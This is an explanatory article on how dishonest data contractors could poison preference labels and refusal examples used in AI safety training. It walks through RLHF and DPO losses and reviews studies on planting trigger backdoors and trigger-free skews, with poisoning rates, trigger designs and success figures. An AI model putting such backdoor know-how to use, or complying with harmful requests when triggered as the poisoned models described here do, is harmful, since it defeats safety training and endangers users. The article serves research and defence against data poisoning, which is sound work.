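# Poisoning of AI safety training data by the contractors who write it

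## How contractors' labels and examples shape a model's safety behavior

Companies that build AI chat models pay contractors to produce some of the data those models learn from. The contractors usually work through a vendor, a firm that recruits them and sells their labels and writing to AI companies. For some tasks, they compare two model answers and mark the better one. For others, they write the answer, often a refusal, that the model should give to a harmful request. This work makes up a very small part of the text a large model learns from, but it matters a good deal for safety because it directly affects when the model helps and when it declines.

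A dishonest contractor could use that influence to poison the training data, which means deliberately corrupting it to change what a model learns. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pointed out that companies often gather this kind of data from external contractors, whom adversaries could infiltrate. They added that researchers have studied the practical side of such an attack less than they have studied tampering with the public web. How much a dishonest contractor could achieve depends on what happens to a label or an example after the contractor submits it.

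### From the contractor's screen to the trained model

Before contractors are involved, the company trains a model to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The resulting model writes fluently, but it will continue a threatening letter as readily as a recipe. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this by turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using about 40 contractors hired on the freelancing site Upwork and through the vendor Scale AI. OpenAI's method belongs to a family called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) still describes as the dominant way of fitting models to human preferences.

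In a refusal example, the contractor pairs a request, such as one for help with a threatening letter to a former tenant, with the answer the model should give, which is a short refusal, perhaps with an offer to draft a lawful notice instead. Supervised fine-tuning, the first step, trains the model to reproduce such answers. For each word of the refusal, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that word more probable given the request and the words before it. Ouyang and colleagues had about 13,000 prompts for this step and ran through the whole set 16 times. Their contractors' examples covered every sort of task, and during training the company put helpfulness first even where a request might be harmful. In an experiment on safety training, Souly and colleagues used refusal examples that each paired a harmful question with a refusal.

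A single example of a refusal changes a model's behavior little, but many together teach it a habit of refusing that extends to requests no contractor wrote. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes this generalization from relatively few human examples to safe behavior in general as a main benefit of training on human feedback, and the paper's attack relies on the same property.

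The second step is collecting preferences. The fine-tuned model produces two answers to one prompt, and a contractor marks the better one. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reproduces the guidelines given to its 16 paid or recruited judges, which give a fair idea of what a contractor sees. The query appears above two reports, shown side by side and neutrally labeled "Report 1" and "Report 2". Below them are a forced choice between the two and a short box for the main reason. Only the choice goes into training; the researchers kept the written reason for audits. For the tenant letter, suppose one answer declines and the other is the letter. An honest contractor marks the refusal as better, and the record becomes a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. A label flip swaps the chosen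 and rejected answers.

Some interfaces collect more preference data from each task. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, then split each ranking into all its possible pairs, which gave between 6 and 36 preference pairs per prompt.

No company can have people judge every answer a model produces in training. In the third step it therefore trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can:

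$$L_{\mathrm{reward}}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\left(r_\phi(x_i,y_i^{+}) - r_\phi(x_i,y_i^{-})\right)$$

The formula averages the loss over $N$ preference pairs. In pair $i$, $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i^{+}$ is the answer the contractor chose and $y_i^{-}$ is the one the contractor rejected. The reward model, with weights $\phi$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that a person would pick $y_i^{+}$, which is 50% when the gap is zero and close to 100% when $y_i^{+}$ scores much higher. The loss on the pair is the negative logarithm of this probability.

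Suppose, for illustration, that the refusal already scores 2 points above the threatening letter. The formula then gives an 88% chance that a contractor will prefer the refusal, and an honest label adds a loss of 0.13. A flipped label adds a loss of 2.13 and pushes on the score gap about seven times as hard, in the opposite direction. The formula doesn't account for whether a label is honest, but other labels limit the damage. If 1 in 100 labels on near-identical comparisons is wrong, the loss is smallest at a gap of about 4.6 points in favor of the refusal. If 10 in 100 are wrong, the best gap shrinks to 2.2 points, which still favors the refusal.

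The fourth step is reinforcement learning. The main model writes fresh answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program shifts the main model's weights toward answers with high scores. In symbols, it looks for the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximizes

$$S(\theta) - \beta\,K(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the main model's weights, and $S(\theta)$ is the average score of the answers that the model writes to prompts from the stock. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from the end of supervised fine-tuning. $K(\theta)$, called the KL divergence, measures how far it has moved, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. To calculate $K(\theta)$, one divides the probability that the model gives to each of its answers by the frozen copy's probability for the same answer, then averages the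 logarithms of these ratios. Contractors label nothing at this stage, so the click on the tenant letter affects the main model only through the scores it helped to shape.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a shorter way and trains the main model on the preference pairs themselves. Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective above and worked out what its ideal solution looks like. They found that the score of an answer can be rewritten as $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since the reward model's loss contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, that extra term cancels, and what remains is

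$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[g_\theta(x_i,y_i^{+}) - g_\theta(x_i,y_i^{-})\right]\right), \quad\text{where } g_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The symbols $N$, $x_i$, $y_i^{+}$, $y_i^{-}$ and $\sigma$ have the same meanings as in the reward model's loss. $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ is the frozen copy's probability for the same answer. $g_\theta$ measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability, and $\beta$ scales the comparison. Every update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Flipping the label on the tenant letter would push the main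 model toward writing the letter, with no reward model in between. Having a separate reward model may give a company some protection, since Rando and Tramèr found it much easier to corrupt a reward model than the chat model trained from it.

### Hidden behaviors and general tilts

An attacker who poisons training data may want to give the model a backdoor or a tilt. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or some other feature of the text. For example, a model with a backdoor might refuse to write a tenant letter for anyone who doesn't know the trigger. A tilt is a general change in the model's behavior that needs no trigger, such as refusing less often or favoring some company or cause whenever it comes up.

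Tilts and backdoors behave differently because of how the flipped labels affect the reward model's loss. Flips meant to produce a tilt sit among honest labels on similar prompts, and the honest majority counteracts them, as in the example with the 2.2-point gap. Flips meant to produce a backdoor appear only on prompts with the trigger. Honest contractors have no reason to use it, so hardly any honest pair contradicts the flips, and the reward model can lower its loss by learning an exception for the trigger. A backdoor also leaves behavior on ordinary prompts unchanged, which is why Souly and colleagues warn that typical evaluations can miss it. Any tester can find a tilt, but must then distinguish it from honest mistakes and the contractors' sincere taste.

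Attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, the test prompts contain the trigger, and Souly and colleagues also report how often the model behaves normally without the trigger and how often it does so when given a similar phrase instead. For a tilt, the rate is of little use until one subtracts an unpoisoned model's rate on the same prompts. For reward models, Rando and Tramèr instead measure the share of test pairs in which the safe answer outscores the harmful one when the trigger is present, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

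The poisoning rate is the share of a training set that is poisoned, and is easy to confuse with the number of poisoned items. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, 212 poisoned pairs made up 0.5% of the dataset, but they would make up only 0.05% of a dataset ten times as large. If an attack's success depends on the rate, a company can protect itself by buying more data. More data helps much less if success depends on the number of poisoned items, as Souly and colleagues found for the backdoors they tested.

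### What a contractor can and cannot touch

A contractor's reach differs from task to task, and a good deal turns on who supplies the prompt.

| Item | Who supplies the prompt | Who supplies the answer | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal example | Contractor or company | Contractor | No one, unless the company reviews it |
| Preference pair, Anthropic 2022 | Contractor | The company's models | The same contractor |
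| Preference pair, OpenAI 2022 | Mostly customers, some contractors | The company's models | Contractor |
| Answer in reinforcement learning | Company, from its stock of prompts | The model in training | Reward model |

Writing answers gives a contractor the most direct control, because the model learns to reproduce them. With preference pairs, the contractor only chooses between two texts generated by someone else's software. In both cases, the contractor has no access to the weights or training code and no say in which items the company later drops. In reinforcement learning, the contractor cannot write or label the model's answers.

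Prompts are the only part of the preference data that a company may reuse in reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr call this reuse, with the trigger still in the prompts, a crucial assumption of their attack, and they base it on Anthropic's published practice. The assumption would have been false at OpenAI in 2022, where the roughly 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning came only from customers, although contractors had written some of the prompts for the earlier steps.

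Three kinds of people could misuse this access. A malicious contractor intends harm when hired or develops that intent later. A bribed or coerced contractor is an ordinary worker who submits what somebody else asks for. The third is an outsider who works from a contractor's account, perhaps without the owner's knowledge. All three can corrupt the same items, so the results of an experiment on poisoned data apply equally to each. They differ in how they might be detected. Vetting at the time of hiring has some chance of catching a malicious applicant, but very little chance of catching a worker who becomes malicious after two years of honest work. Identity checks at login help detect an outsider but not a bribed contractor.

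### How Anthropic collected its preference data in 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) gives the most useful public description of such work. Anthropic recruited contractors on Upwork and on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 80% of the data came from Mechanical Turk. Each contractor chatted with a model, chose between two possible replies at each turn and continued from the chosen one, so the same person wrote the prompts and judged the answers.

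For the harmlessness data, contractors tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the *more harmful* reply. The reply they didn't pick counts as the better one for training. The first round yielded 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness. Rando and Tramèr used the first round's harmlessness data for their simulated attack.

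The researchers deliberately kept quality control light. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well, so they spot-checked the writing of the most prolific contractors, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, or about 4% each on average. They kept a list of those whose dialogues were varied and sophisticated, and banned a few people for very poor work. They did not use agreement on labels to decide who stayed, so no one was removed based on redundant labeling (combining several people's labels for the same item) or gold questions (test items with known answers mixed into the work). When the researchers later compared their own choices with the contractors', the two matched about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

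OpenAI screened its contractors more strictly in the same year. They had to pass a test, and Coyne notes that one criterion was a soft cutoff at 75% agreement with the researchers on certain labels. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. At either company, more than a quarter of honest choices conflicted with someone else's honest choice, so a single odd label was not evidence of poisoning.

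Rando and Tramèr observe that the process could be more robust if one person wrote the prompt and another ranked the answers. They add that Anthropic had not explored this because a single contractor per prompt gave good results. This was reasonable for Anthropic's purposes in 2022, because Bai and colleagues wanted to find out whether the training method worked. They hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

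### What companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic soon reduced its dependence on human labels for harmlessness. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), its researchers trained their starting models on human judgments of helpfulness only. A language model then judged harmlessness by applying written principles, and the researchers kept human harmlessness labels for comparison. Coyne describes this kind of AI feedback as a major trend and says it is cheaper than human feedback and, according to early studies, about as good.

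People have stayed in the process, however. In 2025, Anthropic listed data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the training sources for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, has a short passage on what it calls crowd workers. The company engages them through "data work platforms" for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The passage covers fair pay and wellness standards in procurement contracts, but not the number of workers or labels, or how the company checks them.

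OpenAI has published even less about this. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company and its vendors create data to improve the models on many kinds of tasks. The only example it gives is material resembling real office work, produced by experienced professionals. It also says that specialized models may generate training examples for safety, among other purposes. The data and training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that reinforcement learning helps the model follow the company's safety policies, but does not mention human labels.

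European law now requires the training summaries, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for what they contain. Open Future's *AIA transparency template blueprint v.2.0* (2024), a fuller form proposed by a European civil society group, would have had companies explain how they recruit the people who label data, what tasks they set them and how they make sure the labels are accurate. The forms that Anthropic and OpenAI filled in have no such fields. On this subject, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions only "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" and does not state who supplied the preferences. Other developers do not seem much more forthcoming. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a survey by a research group in Ireland, found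 80 such summaries, reported problems of vagueness and incompleteness, and listed 46 models for which it could find no summary.

Paid outsiders still choose between model answers for at least one leading company. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of a current model's safety training depends on those choices, or whether a second person ever reviews them. Any estimate of what one contractor could do to a 2026 model therefore has to rely on accounts of how the work was organized in 2022.

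## Planting a backdoor through preference labels

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr published the first study of how a contractor could plant a general-purpose backdoor by mislabeling preference pairs. Earlier poisoning attacks on language models had narrower aims, such as making a model write negatively about one chosen name. Rando and Tramèr wanted a trigger that would make the model comply with any harmful request that included it and still refuse those without it.

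The imagined attacker does the job that Anthropic gave its contractors in 2022. The attacker writes a prompt that asks for something harmful, adds the trigger, reads the model's two answers and labels the more harmful one as better. Harmful prompts attract no suspicion, because the company pays contractors to write them.

### How the reward model responded

Hiring contractors and generating new answers would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on Anthropic's published harmlessness data, a set of about 42,500 preference pairs. They picked pairs at random, added a trigger word to each prompt and flipped the label. They then trained Meta's open LLaMA-2 models, released in 2023, with 7 billion (7B) and 13 billion (13B) parameters, starting with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. They kept the poisoned answers in at this stage for simplicity, but state that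 the attack also works when this stage leaves them out.

They turned the fine-tuned models into reward models and used them to score about 2,200 new pairs, once with the original prompts and once with the trigger added. The percentages below are the shares of pairs in which the safer answer got the higher score.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
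|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 1,701 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The reward model normally gets about 73% of its judgments right, so it would get about 27% right if the trigger reversed all of them. The 7B model's accuracy fell to roughly that level at a poisoning rate of 5%, which is why doubling the rate to 10% gained the attacker so little. With only 212 poisoned pairs, accuracy had already fallen two-thirds of the way to that level.

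Accuracy without the trigger stayed within two points of the unpoisoned models. The larger model was no safer than the smaller one. Six other triggers worked about as well as the first. Poisoning only the most harmful conversations, or only those about one crime, gave no consistent advantage over poisoning at random. Both did worse than random poisoning at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

### Why the chat model was harder to corrupt

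A corrupted reward model helps the attacker only if it changes the model that customers talk to, so Rando and Tramèr also ran the reinforcement learning step, using proximal policy optimization (PPO). They gave the resulting chat models 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with an unpoisoned reward model.

At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared at a poisoning rate of 5% and grew stronger at 10%. In the paper's sample answers, the models trained with 4% poisoning refuse a triggered request that the 13B model trained with 5% complies with. The chat model thus needed about ten times as many poisoned pairs as it took to reverse the reward model's judgment.

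Much of the difference arises because the attacker does not write the answers during reinforcement learning. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, only 1 prompt in 200 carries the trigger, and the main model initially tends to decline harmful requests. It has to produce a harmful answer to one of those few prompts by chance before the reward model can reward it. Even then the reward is unreliable, because at that rate the 7B reward model still scores the safer answer higher in 42.5% of triggered pairs. A higher poisoning rate gives the main model more triggered prompts to learn from and makes the reward for harmful answers more reliable.

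Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the method tolerates poison because it already has to tolerate honest disagreement among contractors. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Two variations brought the threshold down to 3%. One was a second pass of reinforcement learning over the same prompts. The resulting backdoor was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%, even though two passes at 3% exposed the model to more triggered prompts in total. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen. The experiment can't establish this, because the second pass added no new prompts and every run used a dataset of the same size. It remains unclear whether an attacker poisoning a dataset ten times as large would need 2,100 pairs or 21,000.

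The other variation was to poison only conversations about murder. At a 3% poisoning rate, the backdoor then worked for requests about murder but carried over poorly to other subjects.

The researchers think reinforcement learning also helps the attacker by spreading the behavior from the poisoned prompts to harmful requests in general. When they trained 7B models by supervised fine-tuning alone, on data that was 5% or 10% poisoned, the trigger did not make the models comply with harmful requests on new subjects.

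The 5% figure rests on assumptions that favor the attacker. One is that contractors' prompts are reused in the main model's reinforcement learning. Otherwise the trigger would never have appeared at that stage, and the model could hardly have learned to obey it. Another is that nobody checks the labels, so more than 2,000 flipped pairs go unnoticed. However, the simulated attacker could use only prompts and answers that Anthropic had collected from its own earlier models, while a real one could write prompts to suit the model under attack. Rando and Tramèr thought a 5% rate might be impractical.

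The trained models were also rather poor. Average safety scores on ordinary prompts held up at every poisoning rate, but in the sample answers, the models trained at the 10% rate answer harmful prompts that lack the trigger with only three dots. A reward model can score that reply as harmless even though a customer would complain about it.

### What changes with direct preference optimization

DPO removes the chat model's main protection. The poisoned pair already contains a harmful answer, so the main model can learn from it even if it would never have written one on its own. It also no longer matters whether the company reuses the contractors' prompts, because the main model trains on them anyway. The attacker is still limited to the harmful text that the company's models happen to produce.

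*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested how much difference this makes. It used the same harmlessness data and the same kind of attack, a trigger plus a label flip, on three open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. On 200 test prompts, the researchers measured how much the trigger lowered the answers' scores from an unpoisoned reward model, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 (declines) to 5 (fully complies). They did not report an attack success rate.

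They compared flipping the labels of random pairs with flipping those of influential pairs, the ones expected to move the model most. They report that a poisoning rate of 0.5% was enough with influential pairs, whereas attacks on PPO had needed 4% or more. The table combines their results for Llama 2 with those for the other two models from the longer preprint, *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024). It shows how much the trigger lowered the score after five passes over the data, so higher numbers mean a stronger backdoor.

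| Model | Random, 0.5% | Influential, 0.5% | Influential, 1% | Random, 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

At 0.5%, flipping influential pairs had a real effect on all three models, while flipping random pairs had no measurable effect. But 0.5% influential poison came close to the effect of 4% random poison only on Llama 2. On Mistral and Gemma it had about half the effect, so 1% would be a fairer headline figure. The number of passes also mattered. With 0.5% influential poison, GPT-4 rated Llama 2's triggered answers at 3.42 after five passes, almost the same as with 4% random poison (3.43), but at only 2.09 after two passes, compared with 1.99 for random poison at the same rate. Lowering $\beta$, the setting that holds the model near its starting point, also made the attack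 more effective.

A contractor would struggle to choose pairs this way. Pathmanathan and colleagues identified the influential pairs using a copy of the target model already trained on the complete, clean dataset. A contractor sees only their own tasks, and the complete dataset doesn't exist until everyone has finished labeling. Using a different model to choose the pairs is unreliable, because the influential pairs vary between models. The most influential 0.5% of pairs for Mistral and for Gemma overlapped by 22%, and Llama 2's barely overlapped with either.

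For an attacker without that knowledge, DPO turned out to be no easier a target than PPO. With random flips, both needed poison in roughly 4% to 5% of the data, and the preprint describes this as a sign that both methods resist random poisoning fairly well. (Without a trigger, the same researchers needed about 25% even with influential pairs.)

The main model's greater resistance is a little surprising, because DPO trains it with nearly the same loss as a reward model, and 212 random label flips are enough to plant a backdoor in a reward model. The difference is probably that a reward model only has to judge two finished texts, while a chat model has to write one.

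Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this explanation in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. Most of their work concerns supervised fine-tuning, but in one experiment they ran a single pass of DPO on Anthropic's preference data with a poisoning rate of 10%. The trigger was the subject of artificial intelligence. In each poisoned pair, the chosen answer included an unsolicited negative view of AI, and the rejected answer gave similar information without it.

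After training, Qwen2.5-7B gave the poisoned answer a higher probability than the alternative in 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, up from 1.3%. For Pythia-2.8B, an older and smaller model, the share rose from 6.5% to 98.7%. But when the models wrote their own answers to new prompts about AI, Qwen took the negative view only 7% of the time and Pythia 30%, both up from 1%.

The DPO loss can fall even as the model becomes less likely to write the poisoned answer, because the loss depends only on how the probability of one answer changes relative to the other. Suppose training makes the poisoned answer half as probable as before and the rejected answer a hundredth as probable. The ratio between them has then moved fiftyfold in the attacker's favor, so the loss has fallen. Wu and colleagues suggest this focus on relative preference as one possible reason for their low success rates. Part of the shortfall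 may have a simpler cause. They measured the model's judgment on the training pairs but its writing on new prompts, and some of what a model learns from particular pairs never generalizes.

### How the effect grows with the poisoning rate

The attacks so far involve a handful of models, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the model attacked. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the same DPO attacks on 21 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

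In one attack, researchers tried to make models mention a target (Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration) whenever a trigger appeared. They poisoned 3% of a dataset of about 160,000 pairs by having GPT-4o-mini work the target into the chosen answer. A contractor who can only mark one answer as better could not do this, because it requires editing the answers. Averaged over the four targets, the share of triggered answers that mentioned the target rose by between 0.7 percentage points (Yi-1.5-9b) and 82 percentage points (Qwen-1.5-14b), depending on the model.

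Model size did not explain the spread. Larger models in the Qwen-2.5 family tended to be more vulnerable, but Llama-2-13b scored 12 while Llama-2-7b scored 67. Results also varied widely within a single model. The same procedure made Llama-2-7b mention Trump in nearly all triggered answers but Tesla in about 4%. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, the result ranged from 5% to 97% depending on the trigger. Success or failure on one model with one trigger is therefore weak evidence about any other combination.

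The other attack is closer to what a contractor could do. It poisoned 5% of the UltraFeedback dataset, or about 3,100 pairs, flipping labels so that the trigger would make answers worse in one respect. The trigger cut helpfulness by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, on a scale where the unpoisoned models scored between 41 and 65. Honesty fell less, by 12 points at most. In a separate run on Anthropic's data, a similar attack lowered Llama-2-7b's harmlessness by 23 points under DPO and by 16 under IPO, a related method that the researchers think is less prone to overfitting. In most of these experiments, behavior without the trigger stayed within about 2% of an unpoisoned model's.

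Fu and colleagues then varied the poisoning rate between 0.01% and 5% and found that the logarithm of the effect rises roughly in a straight line:

$$\ln f = a\,r + b$$

Here $f$ is the share of triggered answers that mention the chosen name, $r$ is the poisoning rate as a fraction (0.03 for 3%), $a$ sets how steeply the effect grows, and $b$ sets how often the name comes up with no poison. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, the fit gave $a = 143.37$ and $b = -7.41$ and accounted for 97% of the variation.

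The formula supports a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behavior. Adding poison multiplies the rate of the target behavior, so a very low rate stays low at first. The formula predicts that Llama-3-8b will mention Tesla in about 1 answer in 1,650 with no poison and 1 in 800 with 0.5% poison, which is still too rare for a working backdoor. The predicted rate rises to 1 in 22 at 3% and nearly 4 in 5 at 5%. Most of the increase therefore comes between 3% and 5%, the same range in which poisoning succeeded against Rando and Tramèr's chat models.

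The line can't continue forever either, because no share can exceed 100%. For Llama-3-8b and Trump, the fitted formula already predicts 188% at a rate of 3%, where the true figure was about 87%. That was also the poorest of the six published fits. It seems safest to read the relation as describing how a backdoor starts to take hold, for one kind of content, in models of this size.

Rewording the trigger greatly weakened the backdoor but did not always remove it. Llama-3-8b's loss of helpfulness fell from 48 points with the original phrase to between 2 and 19 with paraphrases. The backdoor could also respond to triggers that were absent from the training data. The researchers put a line stating the current year in every prompt and poisoned only those dated 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness was about 63 for prompts dated 2020 to 2023, dropped to 27 for the poisoned years, and stayed near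 30 for 2026 and 2027, which were not in the training data. A backdoor of this sort would activate when the date reached the poisoned years, without anyone typing a secret word.

### Tests on newer models

The models in these experiments are old by 2026 standards, and much of the newer work on poisoning studies other stages of training. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) came closest to updating Rando and Tramèr's experiment. They attacked six open models, the most recent from Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 series, at poisoning rates of 1% and 10%. Like Rando and Tramèr, they used Anthropic's harmlessness data, but they added triggers only to violent requests.

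Llama-3.1-8B, trained with DPO on data poisoned with Rando and Tramèr's trigger word, gave harmful answers to 71% of triggered violent requests at a poisoning rate of 1%, and to 87% at 10%. Gemma-2B, a smaller model trained with PPO, reached 62.5% at 1%. These results at 1% look like a large improvement for the attacker over the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed.

Several factors partly explain this result. The attack targets a single kind of request, and Rando and Tramèr also found that narrow backdoors need less poisoned data. The poisoned answers were used in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly to write them, as well as in DPO. (In PoisonBench, moving the attack to supervised fine-tuning raised success on Llama-3-8b from 43% to 95%.) The models were also not very safe before the attack. At a poisoning rate of 1%, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to about 24% of ordinary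 inputs, and to 48% of violent requests that had an unfamiliar angry remark in place of the trigger word. The trigger word therefore accounts for much less than the full 71%.

The researchers were mainly interested in a looser kind of trigger, one that would activate the backdoor whenever a violent request came from someone who sounded angry, whatever words they used. After training on varied angry remarks at a poisoning rate of 1%, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 72% of violent requests accompanied by new angry remarks. At a rate of 10%, the figure was 86%. An angry user could set off this backdoor without knowing it exists, whereas a secret word is useful mainly to someone who knows it.

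Dutta and colleagues also found PPO slightly harder to poison than DPO, though not in every case. With the fixed trigger word at a rate of 10%, Gemma-2B gave harmful answers 70% of the time under PPO and 68% under DPO. On this evidence, choosing PPO over DPO gives a company little protection by itself.

More recent papers mostly address the problem indirectly. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) tests a new attack through supervised fine-tuning on models as recent as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. It includes the attack on human feedback for comparison, but only on the original Llama 2 7B, because that model is the only one with public code and trained weights for the attack. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data can plant a safety-bypassing trigger during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check (whether a sum is right, for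 instance) replaces human preferences. The result is still a reason not to treat reinforcement learning as a barrier in itself. Reinforcement learning slowed Rando and Tramèr's attacker partly because human labels reached it only through the reward model.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a 2025 theoretical analysis which found that misleading a model trained on a fixed preference dataset may require adding many poisoned pairs. The paper itself studies label flips under DPO for a simplified class of models, in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is essentially a weighted sum of the answer's features.

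All the experiments on preference labels described here used a dataset collected once. Companies can also work in rounds, as Anthropic did in 2022, with contractors labeling answers from the latest version of the model. This could help an attacker who stays for several rounds. Once the trigger worked a little, the model would write some harmful answers to triggered prompts, and the attacker could label those as better. That would remove much of what protected the chat model in 2023. Working in rounds could equally hurt the attacker, since every round adds new honest labels and gives someone another chance to notice a strange word in the prompts. Rando and Tramèr warned that their attack might behave differently with data collected this way, and none of the later tests described here used such data.

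None of these studies reproduces a production pipeline. The largest model they tested has 14 billion parameters, and most of the DPO experiments trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The preference data came from public sets, mainly Anthropic's from 2022, and the attacker's labels went into training without any quality control. A leading company in 2026 trains a far larger model in many more stages. Those stages might remove a backdoor or leave it intact, and no published result on preference labels shows which.

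## Skewing a model's behavior through preference labels without a trigger

Skewing a model without a trigger changes its answers for every user, and honest labels on similar prompts counteract the change. The number of poisoned labels needed therefore depends considerably on whether the honest labels affect the trait the attacker wants to change, such as the length of the answers, the opinions in them or their factual claims.

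### Longer answers and favored subjects

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model long-winded. Padded answers cost customers money because AI companies commonly charge by the token (a word or part of one). The researchers started with a public set of about 330,000 preference pairs labeled for harmlessness. They flipped 5% of the labels, or roughly 16,500, to favor the longer answer in each pair. They then trained a reward model on the altered data and used PPO to train LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, against it.

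One version flipped labels at random among the pairs where the shorter answer had won. The other flipped the labels whose reversal looked likely to add the most length and reduce safety the least.

| Labels | Average answer, in tokens | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63 | – | 7.4% |
| 5% flipped at random | 74 | 57% | 13.7% |
| 5% flipped by selection | 86 | 73% | 9.9% |

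The selected flips did better on both counts, but selecting them required access to the whole dataset, which the researchers describe as a worst case. A contractor sees only a small part of the data, so the random flips better indicate what a contractor could achieve. They made answers about a sixth longer and nearly doubled the share of harmful ones. A company running its usual safety tests might well have noticed the increase in harmful answers before the increase in length.

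The effect on punctuation was much larger. When the researchers selected flips that favored exclamation marks, again at 5%, the frequency of these marks in the answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. The people who labeled this dataset were judging harmlessness, so their choices probably did little to discourage exclamation marks.

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack meant to make a model bring up a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, and treat it favorably or unfavorably. The attack adds new preference pairs instead of flipping the labels on existing ones. The researchers used Google's PaLM 2 model to write the poisoned answers. They added 3,500 pairs to a set of 349,000 from Reddit, a poisoning rate of 1%, and 2,000 pairs to Anthropic's 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, which they report as 4.6%. They also added some of the poisoned answers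 to the supervised fine-tuning data.

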